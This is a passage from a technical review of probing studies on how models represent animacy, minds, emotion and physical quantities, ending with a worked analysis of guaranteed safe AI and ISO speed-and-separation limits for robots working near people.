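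The directions from stories and from images had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, where 1 means identical and 0 means orthogonal. Directions that are far from parallel can therefore have similar effects. This weakens Kwon's argument that steering towards recognition can't just be suppressing feedback, since that argument relies on the two directions being nearly orthogonal.

### The animacy circuit

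Before a model can attribute intentions or emotions, it needs some way to tell what could have them. Linguists use the term "animacy" for the distinction between living, acting beings and everything else. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested this distinction with pairs of unfinished sentences. "The bridge was inspected by the" should end with a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should end with a thing, such as a storm.

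One study tested language models on pairs of sentences. For each sentence, it compared the average score a model gave to several hundred nouns for people with the average for several hundred nouns for things. To pass a pair, a model had to score people higher in the first sentence and things higher in the second. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. GPT-2 and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters passed only 45 to 50%.

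The researchers then looked for a circuit, a set of connections between a model's components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. They ran the "flooded" sentence but gave selected connections the values they have in the "inspected" sentence, and measured how much of the preference for people this restored:

faithfulness = (m_patched − m_flooded) / (m_inspected − m_flooded)

Here m is the average score for people minus the average score for things. If m is 2 for "inspected" and −1 for "flooded", and the swap raises the second value to 1.55, faithfulness is 2.55/3, or 85%. Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections by their estimated effect and kept the smallest set that reached this level. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13% in the other models. Random sets of the same size restored almost none of the preference, and removing the 20 most important connections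 from a full model eliminated nearly all of it.

The 85% applies only to pairs the model already got right, so the circuits explain most of a behaviour that appears about half the time. The circuits also differ between models, as their sizes show, although early processing of the verb is important in all of them.

Changing the task exposed further limits. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets. The new sentences come from BLiMP, a standard set of grammar tests, and the new completions are names instead of common nouns.

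| Model | New sentences | New completions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

When both changed, the full models still did well but the circuits did not, so the models must also handle animacy through other connections.

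The answer in these sentences can mostly be predicted from the verb. Verbs that call for people and verbs that call for things already form separate groups in the embeddings that enter the first layer, so a model could succeed by learning which nouns tend to follow which verbs. The test also leaves out animals, so it measures whether a model can identify who could have inspected a bridge and provides little evidence about whether it can identify what is alive or can feel.

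### Persons, agency and experience

Psychologists have found that people judge minds along two dimensions, which *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) calls agency (the ability to make and carry out plans) and experience (the ability to sense and feel). No published probes appear to test whether a language model represents either capacity separately, or whether it has a general concept of a person.

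The closest evidence comes from *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), which identifies a direction in Llama-3-8B for attributing a mind to non-human things such as robots, animals and the ocean. Safety training changed how this direction relates to what the model treats as unsafe, but did not significantly change the corresponding relation for theory of mind. When the researchers reduced the influence of safety training in three models, the models attributed more mind to chatbots, robots and animals, but their theory-of-mind test scores did not change significantly.

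Judging what has a mind therefore seems partly separate from working out what a character believes, so success at tracking beliefs doesn't show that a model can judge what has a mind. Kim and colleagues used a single direction for having a mind in general, so their result doesn't show whether a model represents agency or experience.

Other work assumes that there is a person and studies their traits. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) trained probes for impressions of warmth and competence and found that they did better than word counts. Such a probe may describe the writer of a message well without representing what distinguishes a person from an object such as a printer.

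A direct test could use entities that have only one of the two capacities, such as a company, which can make plans but can't feel pain, or a newborn baby, which can feel pain but can't make plans. Researchers could train a probe for the capacity to feel on some kinds of entity and test it on others, with static word vectors as a baseline. Then, in a story about a shelf falling on a shop-window dummy, they could replace the model's value for the dummy's capacity to feel with its value for a person standing still, and check whether the model now predicts an injury.

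### Results on the four tests

In this table, "partly" means that a concept passed in some models or conditions but failed in others, or that a control did not rule out another explanation.

| Concept | Decodable | Beyond the input | In new conditions | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated wish for praise or criticism | Yes | Yes, against word counts | Yes, for new wordings | Partly: steering had a clear effect in three of six models |
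| Unstated wish | Yes | Partly: word counts reach 65% | Partly: 63–83% from warm to neutral messages | Not shown |
| Intent to harm | Yes | Partly: a grudge raises the reading | Yes, from everyday events to a clinic | Partly: steering also changes other motives |
| Emotion | Yes | Partly: much of the arrangement is in the words | Yes for pleasantness and from stories to faces, no for intensity | Yes |
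| Animacy | Yes | No: the verb gives it away | Partly: circuits fail when sentences and completions both change | Yes, on the pairs the model gets right |
| Person, agency or experience | Only for having a mind in general | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

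## Studies that test physical and social knowledge side by side

Most of the experiments so far tested either physical quantities or social concepts, usually with different kinds of model for each. Five studies apply the same method to both. Most of these measure a model's answers or its ratings of words, and only one measures its activations.

### Matching sentences to contexts

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, tested 20 open language models using the probabilities the models gave to sentences. The 4,374 items cover 11 domains, and each has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and he turns left in one context and right in the other. One target places the piano to his right, and the other places it to his left. A model gets half a point for each target it rates as more probable after the matching context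 than after the other one. Guessing scores 50%, and a general preference for one target doesn't raise the score.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The gap is the difference between people and the average model.

| Domain | Average model | Best model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 14.1 |
| Social properties | 83.9 | 90.5 | 99.7 | 15.8 |
| Material dynamics | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 9.5 |
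| Social relations | 76.1 | 85.6 | 99.2 | 23.1 |
| Quantitative properties | 72.5 | 82.3 | 98.6 | 26.1 |
| Physical dynamics | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 12.7 |
| Agent properties | 68.3 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 29.2 |
| Physical interactions | 67.2 | 75.9 | 91.0 | 23.8 |
| Material properties | 66.9 | 75.5 | 92.1 | 25.2 |
| Physical relations | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 | 25.9 |
| Spatial relations | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 34.3 |

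Models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations, but people also found the social items easier. Across the three social domains, models averaged 82% and people almost 100%. Across the five physical and material domains, models averaged 70% and people 89%. Models therefore trailed people by similar margins, about 18 points on social items and 19 on physical ones. Agent properties, the domain that includes what people like and prefer, had the second-largest gap between models and people.

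Some of the human errors come from flawed items. In one item, it is supposed to be plausible that Chao can't see a cooler inside a car, but raters disagreed, presumably because cars have windows.

Word associations may also have made the social items easier. In one item, someone is either polite or rude to another person, and the targets use "respecting" and "insulting". A model can match these words without knowing how people interact, but no similar association links turning left with a piano on the right. Ivanova and colleagues built a baseline that only adds up word vectors, and its scores across domains predicted the language models' scores but not people's. In a statistical analysis that accounted for sentence length, word frequency and item design, scores still differed between domains, but material dynamics was slightly easier than social interactions. The analysis did not include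 the word-vector baseline, so associations could explain part of the remaining differences.

Models may have spatial information despite their low spatial scores. Tehenan and colleagues could read stated spatial relations from activations almost perfectly. But they did not study movement, and when Ali turns, the model has to work out the new relation itself.

Scores also depended on how the researchers tested the models. When asked to rate how much sense each combination made, many models gave the same number every time. If ties count as errors, MPT-7B scored 2% on these ratings and 73% when the researchers used sentence probabilities.

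The best model overall reached 80%, compared with 95% for people. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and there appear to be no published EWoK results by domain for the leading models of 2026.

### Questions about videos

In *VKnowU*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested 28 newer vision-language models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about 1,249 videos. On world-centred questions, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 73.9%, while people scored 95.8%. On human-centred questions, the best model, the largest InternVL3.5, scored 81.9%, while people scored 90.6%.

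The raw percentages are misleading because guessing would get 45.5% of the world-centred questions right but only 30.3% of the human-centred ones. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 68.3% on world-centred questions and 65.3% on human-centred ones, so it seems slightly better at physics. A fairer measure is how far a model gets from chance to human performance:

(model − chance) / (people − chance)

By this measure, GPT-5-mini covers 45% of the distance on world-centred questions and 58% on human-centred ones. The table shows the same measure for the best model on each type of question.

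| Question type | Chance | Best model | People | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | 50.0% | 60.5% | 97.5% | 22% |
| Spatial awareness | 31.9% | 62.7% | 95.4% | 49% |
| What happens next | 50.0% | 81.6% | 87.9% | 83% |
| Mental states | 25.0% | 79.7% | 88.1% | 87% |
| Intentions | 25.0% | 85.4% | 93.6% | 88% |
| Possible uses of objects | 50.0% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 92% |
| Social relations | 25.0% | 85.0% | 89.2% | 93% |
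| Materials | 50.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 94% |

The shortfall on world-centred questions comes entirely from intuitive physics and spatial awareness. Models recognise materials and the possible uses of objects about as well as they recognise social relations, so "physical knowledge" is too broad a category for a single score.

The intuitive physics videos are also unusually difficult because they come from IntPhys 2. Sampling four frames per second instead of one raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's world-centred score only from 55.2% to 56.6%, which suggests that missing frames explain little of its failure.

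Language may have helped more with the questions about people. Jiang and colleagues found that many of the original human-centred questions could be answered from the wording or the soundtrack. They removed a question if at least two of three text-only models usually got it right, so questions that only one model could answer stayed in. A language model then wrote new wrong answers, which may have introduced new cues. A good score on questions about intentions therefore doesn't show that a model inferred the intentions from the video.

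Models that scored well on one world-centred task tended to score well on the others, and the same was true of the human-centred tasks, but there was little correlation between the two groups. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence of two largely independent abilities. The pattern may also reflect training data, since the leading proprietary models did better on world-centred questions and the best open models did better on human-centred ones.

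### Ratings of words

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words on properties such as pleasantness or smell, and a language model can answer the same questions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared ratings of about 4,442 English words from people and from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings included how exciting or calming a word such as "flower" is, and how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

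Xu and colleagues compared models' agreement with people to the agreement between one person and another. For features not tied to a particular sense or body part, a model's agreement with people was not measurably lower in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for sensory features and 2 of 20 for motor features, and all six of those involved GPT-4.

This result doesn't show that models represent social concepts better than physical ones. Models did best on features that include pleasantness and excitement, but also concreteness and the size of the thing a word refers to. None of the questions covers social interaction or whether something is alive. The motor questions don't test physics, since a model could be wrong about how people use their torsos and still predict where a thrown hammer will land.

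In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 newer models to rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, including a social one. The table gives the correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings. "Internal" covers emotion, thought, morality and whether a word is positive or negative, and "magnitude" covers space, quantity and time.

| Model | Sensory | Motor | Internal | Social | Magnitude |
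|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Sensory ratings are much worse than social ones in small models but better in the three leading models. The sensory weakness that Xu and colleagues found in models from 2023 has therefore largely disappeared. The motor weakness persists, although the motor score comes from a single question about self-motion and so depends heavily on how a model interprets that question. Magnitude, the group closest to physical quantities, scored below the social dimension in all 21 models.

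The two studies' results on visual training also conflict. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features closely tied to vision. The strength of that tie explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across features, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and found a sensory correlation of 0.81 for the text-only version and 0.30 for the one that also processes images. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the two Qwen3 versions may also differ in other respects, so neither comparison isolates the effect of images.

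### Ratings tested against brain recordings

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, seem to contradict Xu and colleagues. They report that models differ most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness. They also collected ratings, but they compared them through brain activity:

1. Twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions.
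2. A speaker told eight stories containing these words while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields produced by her or his brain. Later, 22 listeners heard the stories in the scanner.
3. The researchers used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used this prediction to predict the listeners' activity.

Overall, the models' ratings predicted the listeners' activity as well as human ratings did, and they were about as good at predicting how much each listener understood. Differences appeared only when Hong and colleagues examined the three dimensions separately, and the evidence differs for each.

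Animacy stood out when the researchers compared how the ten dimensions relate to each other in the brain data. But a second measure tested whether a model's ratings predict anything that human ratings miss, and there animacy was the only dimension on which no model diverged from people. Socialness diverged in only two of the five models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, while causality diverged in three, so the case for singling out socialness is weak.

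Emotion diverged in all five models, but the rating scale may be partly responsible. Raters scored emotion from −6 (very negative) to 6 (very positive), and the researchers then rescaled the scores to 1–7. A neutral word therefore scores about 4 on emotion, whereas an unrelated word scores 1 on any other dimension. Most words in the stories were close to neutral, so the emotion signal stays near 4 whenever a rated word occurs. The signal may predict brain activity partly because it marks when those words occur. That would help explain why emotion was the only dimension on which the five models overlapped with people to the same degree.

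Several differences between the two studies could explain why their conclusions diverge:

| | Xu and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Mandarin |
| What they compared | Ratings | Brain activity predicted from ratings |
| Animacy and socialness | Not included | Included |
| Emotion | Pleasantness, excitement and feeling in control | Negative to positive |
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM, Gemini | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |

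The two studies' results probably differ mainly because of their methods and the dimensions they tested. Xu and colleagues didn't test animacy or socialness, so their results can't conflict with Hong and colleagues' on either. A model can rate words for emotion much as people do even if its ratings relate differently to brain activity. Both studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Neither study tested both languages, so the effect of language is unknown.

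Hong and colleagues also found that larger models' ratings of emotion were no closer to people's ratings than smaller models' were. The models may still rate emotion well. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings already correlated with people's at 0.90 and GPT-4's at 0.93, which left little room for improvement.

### Free answers and activations

Ratings show what a model can report when a question names the dimension. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to list four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave hug, friends, joy and sun as example answers for "sympathy". The researchers then sorted the models' answers into categories.

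Internal states and emotions made up 32.5% of people's answers but only 8 to 14% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Verbal associations made up 45 to 48% of the models' answers and 26% of people's. The researchers also measured whether models and people used each category for the same words. The average correlation with people was at most 0.38 for any model, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97.

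In the free answers, the three leading models agreed with people more closely on social content (0.36 to 0.40) than on sensory and motor content (0.20 to 0.33). In the ratings, the same models agreed with people more closely on sensory content than on social content, so the order can depend on the task.

Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine activations in two small Gemma 3 models. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For most dimensions, the best-matching feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Features for space, quantity and time matched the ratings less well.

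A model can fail to give sensible ratings even when its activations contain the relevant information. Gemma 3 4B's sensory ratings had no positive correlation with people's, but one of its features, which responds mainly to words for food, correlated at 0.58 with human sensory ratings.

Strengthening a social feature in Gemma 3 4B raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, while strengthening a sensory feature raised the share of sensory and motor answers by 5.3 points. The strength of the intervention varied between features, so this difference doesn't show that the model uses social concepts more. The experiment also tested which words the model produces, not what it predicts would happen in a situation.

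### How unreliable labels limit scores

A perfect probe would correlate with a simulator's exact labels at 1. But an average rating contains noise, because another group of raters would have given a slightly different average. Its reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the items:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of ratings

highest possible correlation = √reliability

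Suppose the true scores have a variance of 0.64 and the noise adds 0.36, so the ratings have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.64. Even predictions that matched every true score would correlate with the ratings at only √0.64 = 0.80, for a maximum R² of 0.64. A probe with an R² of 0.58 would therefore explain about 91% of the predictable variance, equivalent to an R² of about 0.91 on exact labels.

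Chlapanis and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.75 for space and 0.96 for visual form. These are the expected correlations between the average ratings of two groups of raters. Both averages contain noise, so a model without noise could reach the square roots, 0.87 for space and 0.98 for visual form. Chlapanis and colleagues instead treat the reliabilities themselves as the highest correlations a model could reach. Their average ceiling of 0.87 should therefore be about 0.93, which means the best model's 0.76 leaves more room for improvement than they report.

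Space has the lowest reliability of the 14 dimensions, so noisy labels affect physical concepts as well as social ones. People can measure a distance precisely and still disagree about how strongly a word relates to space. This disagreement may account for some of the models' low magnitude scores.

Researchers can raise reliability by adding raters. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

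kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.15, increasing the number of raters from ten to forty raises the reliability from 0.64 to 0.88 and the highest possible correlation from 0.80 to 0.94. More raters make the average more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. If most people mistake a nervous smile for a friendly one, adding raters won't correct the error.

Correlations also fall when the items are more alike. When Chlapanis and colleagues kept only the more abstract half of their words, the models' average correlation with people fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and the expected correlation between groups of raters fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Relative to people, the models did just as well as before. Dividing the models' correlation by the correlation between groups of raters corrects for both problems only if the models' errors are independent of the raters' errors. A language model trained on human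 writing may share people's biases and so appear more accurate than it is.

### Simple scenes and everyday ones

Physical tests often use simulations of a few objects because simulations provide exact labels. Social tests more often show people in everyday situations. This difference can make physical quantities look easier to decode. Joseph and colleagues decoded motion far better from single-ball clips than from clips with several colliding objects. But some physical tests, such as IntPhys 2, are unusually hard.

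Zhang and colleagues propose testing physical and social reasoning separately before testing them together. Separate tests show where a model fails, but they allow a fair comparison only if the scenes are similarly complex.

The same videos could test both physical and social knowledge. Researchers could film an actor carrying a box towards a colleague, after telling the actor either to hand it over or to walk past. Motion capture would supply the actor's speed, and the instruction would supply the intention without raters. The clips would have to end before the outcome became obvious. Since the actor might slow down before handing over the box, researchers could also train a probe on speed and pose alone to measure how well movement predicts intention.

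Researchers could then train probes for speed and intention on the same activations and test them with new actors and rooms. To find out whether the model uses speed or intention, they could overwrite the value of each one separately and check whether the model's prediction of the next second changes.

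## A physical safety rule: limits on a robot's speed and distance

The accuracy a reading needs depends on its use. In a proposal called guaranteed safe AI, a world model helps prove that an AI system will follow a safety rule. One existing rule for factory robots is simple enough to work through completely, and it shows how much extra distance a robot would need if it relied on a speed read from a learned model.

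### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

| Part | What it supplies | For a robot arm near a person |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world | How quickly the arm can stop and how fast a person can approach |
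| Safety specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable | The arm never touches a person while it is moving |
| Verifier | Checkable evidence that the system meets the specification, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure | A proof that the arm always stops in time |

The verifier can check the AI system's output without knowing how the system produced it. But the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model represents the floor as dry when it is wet, the proof is still valid for the model but doesn't guarantee that the actual robot will be safe.

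Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for possible errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the robot takes ten steps per second. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 75%. This is only a lower bound, and the robot may be much safer because many errors in the model would cause no accident.

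The framework grades world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales, according to how much safety each would provide. World models range from Level 0 to Level 5. Video models such as V-JEPA 2 and Wan best fit Level 1, which covers trained black-box simulators, while Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. Specifications range from Level 0 to Level 7. At Level 4, the rule is written in logic, but uninterpreted neural networks connect some of its terms to the physical world. A rule that relied on a probe for "person" or "speed" would be at this level. Verifiers range from Level 0 to Level 10, and strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

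Dalrymple and colleagues expect a system's models of sensors to be rigorous and its models of social phenomena to be weaker. They also suggest that, instead of predicting what a person will do, the world model can specify a set of things the person might do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of them the person does.

One objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This last reply is weaker, because a model can be accurate without people being able to audit it.

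### From gatekeepers to secure software

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

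In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the capabilities it had sought from this training to arrive soon anyway.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, on proofs for software and hardware. Software is a convenient place to start because a program's behaviour follows from written rules, so the world model needs few assumptions about people or physical objects. The programme also plans to cover physical systems, including power grids controlled by neural networks.

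Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Better proofs therefore don't remove the need for reliable readings of speed, distance or people. The programme also plans monitors that check whether new observations still fit the world model.

### How far a moving arm must stay from a person

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. Its contents are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. One of the methods it allows is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops when a person comes too close. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as

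S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) calculates this distance for a small KUKA arm moving at 2.5 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The paper's totals imply that the robot takes half a second to react and another half second to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
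|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves before the arm has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 1 s | 1.60 m |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 2.5 m/s × 0.5 s | 1.25 m |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking | From the manufacturer's data | 0.07 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Left out | – |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | Left out | – |
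| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Left out | – |
| S_p | Minimum distance | | 2.92 m |

The 0.07 m braking distance is too short for a stopping time of half a second. An arm that brakes evenly from 2.5 m/s over that time travels 0.63 m, which would raise the total to about 3.5 m. The lower total is still enough to show how the rule works.

The formula also gives a speed limit for each distance. If the person is 2.5 m away, the first and third terms take up 1.67 m. That leaves 0.83 m for the arm's movement during its half-second reaction time, so it may move at up to 1.7 m/s. At 2 m the limit is about 0.7 m/s, and below 1.67 m the arm must stand still.

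The proof assumes that the person is at least 2.92 m away when the robot receives the signal to stop. Over the next second, the person can come at most 1.60 m closer and the arm can move at most 1.32 m towards them. These distances add up to 2.92 m, so the arm stops before they meet. The proof covers everything the person could do at up to 1.6 m/s, without predicting what they will do, which is the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for modelling people.

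The proof fails for someone who runs at 3 m/s, because the distance would then have to be 4.32 m. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the general standard for placing safety sensors around machines, does not cover running, jumping or falling. According to the safety-equipment maker Pilz, it assumes speeds of 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for arm and hand movements. These speeds are part of the world model, so the guarantee depends on their accuracy.

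### A speed read from a learned model

Assuming that everyone is always walking towards the arm is safe but inefficient. ISO/TS 15066 also allows the robot to use the person's actual speed to calculate the required distance, so the arm could keep working closer to someone moving slowly. Suppose a probe on a video encoder supplies that speed.

Suppose also that the probe has an R² of 0.95 on held-out clips, and that the speeds in those clips have a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The definition of R² then gives

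mean squared error = (1 − 0.95) × 1² = 0.05

typical error = √0.05 ≈ 0.22 m/s

The formula multiplies the person's speed by the full second that the arm needs to react and stop, so an error of 0.22 m/s changes the distance by 0.22 m, about 8% of 2.92 m. If the probe read the arm's speed instead, the same error would change S_r by only 0.11 m, but it would also affect the braking distance.

An R² of 0.95 is optimistic for new or busy scenes. Joseph and colleagues' probes for velocity had an R² below 0.4 in collisions between several objects. For the same spread of speeds, that would mean a typical error of more than 0.77 m/s. Kneifl and colleagues found a median R² of 0.16 in new scenes before they reset the scale and zero point, which would mean a typical error of 0.92 m/s.

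An error of 0.22 m/s is typical and many errors are larger, so adding 0.22 m to the distance would not make the rule safe. The table shows how often the probe would underestimate the speed by more than a given margin, assuming its errors are normally distributed around zero and it takes ten readings per second.

| Margin | Added distance | Readings too low by more than the margin | On average, one every |
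|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 50% | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 typical error | 0.22 m | 16% | 0.6 seconds |
| 2 typical errors | 0.45 m | 2.3% | 4 seconds |
| 3 typical errors | 0.67 m | 0.13% | 74 seconds |
| 5 typical errors | 1.12 m | 0.00003% | 4 days |

Most of these underestimates wouldn't injure anyone, since the arm is usually further away than the minimum distance. But the bottom rows depend entirely on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed, and R² doesn't measure the shape of the errors. A probe that is exactly right 99% of the time and wrong by 2.24 m/s the other 1% also has a mean squared error of 0.05 and an R² of 0.95, but the rule would need a margin of 2.24 m.

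Chebyshev's inequality limits how common large errors can be, whatever the shape of their distribution. At most 1 in k² readings can be wrong by k times the typical error or more. To limit such errors to at most one in a million readings, k has to be 1,000, which makes the margin 224 m.

Testing can replace the assumption, but it requires many readings. If none of n independent test readings exceeds the margin, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of exceeding it is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million at that confidence therefore takes about three million independent readings under the conditions of actual use, far more than the few hundred clips in typical probing studies. Those conditions may also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them.

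The errors may also be worst for the fastest people, where they matter most. A probe trained to minimise squared error pulls its predictions towards the average, so it would tend to underestimate these people's speeds. With an R² of 0.95, it would typically estimate that someone moving 2 m/s faster than average was only 1.9 m/s faster.

S_h depends on how far the person will move in the next second. Even a perfect reading of their current speed would not be enough to determine this, because someone standing still can start walking. A robot that shortens the distance for a stationary person relies on a prediction that they will stay where they are. Proving that the shorter distance is safe would require a limit on how quickly they can speed up.

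### Learned positions in the formula

Researchers have already used neural networks to supply the person's position. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four types of network that find people or body parts in depth-camera images. They compared the networks' position estimates with motion-capture measurements of markers on one person's body, and used the errors to set Z_d.

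The paper's "upper error bound" is the average error plus the standard deviation. If the errors were normally distributed, about one reading in six would exceed it, so it isn't a worst-case bound. The errors also depended on distance. For networks that locate body parts, the depth error was up to 15 cm at distances below 4 m but could exceed half a metre beyond 5 m.

Delays mattered more than these position errors at close range. The time between capturing an image and slowing the robot increased the required distance by as much as about 1.4 m. The robot still completed a screw-tightening task more than 15% faster than with a laser scanner. Bricher and Müller attribute the faster completion to the scanner's very conservative estimate of C, the distance a body part can reach before the sensor detects it.

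The system didn't detect people at all in certain poses. A larger Z_d does not help in those cases, because there is no position to add it to. Bricher and Müller present their system as a feasibility study and say it would need further work on reliability, as well as safety certification, before use in a factory.

### What sensors and known physics can supply

Applying this rule in a factory doesn't require a learned representation. Sensors in the arm's joints measure its speed, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and the standard supplies a walking speed. Known physics is enough to calculate the rest. Using a probe instead would replace good measurements with worse ones.

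The reply is less convincing when the braking distance depends on something the sensors haven't measured. If an arm brakes with a constant force F from speed v, it travels

S_s = m · v² / (2F)

where m is the mass it has to stop. An arm with an effective moving mass of 10 kg that brakes from 2 m/s with 200 newtons travels 0.10 m. If it is holding a 10 kg box, it travels 0.20 m. The robot can weigh the box by lifting it, but a plan made before the lift has to rely on an estimate. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current text of ISO 10218-2, has a clause on payload settings, but a setting helps only if someone knows what the robot will pick up.

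Friction can make a larger difference. A wheeled robot that brakes as hard as its tyres allow travels v²/(2μg) before stopping, where v is its initial speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². At 2 m/s, it stops in 0.34 m on a dry floor with μ = 0.6 and 2.04 m on an oily patch with μ = 0.1. The robot can measure the friction once its wheels start to slip, but by then it is too late to keep a longer distance.

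The rule covers every hazardous moving part of the robot system, including whatever the arm carries. This is a problem with deformable objects, because joint sensors show where the gripper is but not where the loose end of a metre-long hose will swing.

Engineers can often replace the missing value with a limit, by assuming the heaviest load the arm can lift, the most slippery floor on the site, or a hose that reaches a metre in every direction. These assumptions keep the proof valid but make the robot slower, and in a home or on a building site they may leave it unable to do anything useful. A learned model that could judge mass or friction from appearance would help most in those settings.

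The evidence for readings of mass is much weaker than for speed. Probes recovered mass from video generators, but only in scenes where the ball's size determined its mass. Video can't show whether a closed box holds pillows or books, so even a perfect model would have to give a range of possible masses.

### What counts as a person

ISO/TS 15066 defines the minimum distance as the distance between the robot's hazardous moving parts and "any human in the collaborative workspace". Speed and distance have units, but applying the rule also requires identifying which objects near the arm are human.

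A laser scanner treats every object as a person, so no one is missed through misclassification, but the arm also slows down for every passing transport vehicle. Himmelsbach and colleagues therefore multiplied S_h in the formula by a variable T, which is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine. In their example, this reduces the minimum distance for a vehicle from 2.92 m to 1.32 m.

Their system sets T to 1 if the warmest point in a thermal camera's view is above 24 °C. A vehicle with a hot motor would count as a person, which only wastes time. Mistaking a person for a machine is dangerous because it removes 1.60 m from the distance, as much as seven typical errors of the speed probe.

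This error is a real possibility with one of the two cameras tested. Its wide view covers more of the room, but a person 2.5 m away looked about as warm as an empty scene. If it recognised someone only at 2 m while the arm was moving at full speed, the person would already be 0.92 m too close when the signal to stop came. The other camera could detect people up to 4 m away, but its view is so narrow that a robot might need several of them.

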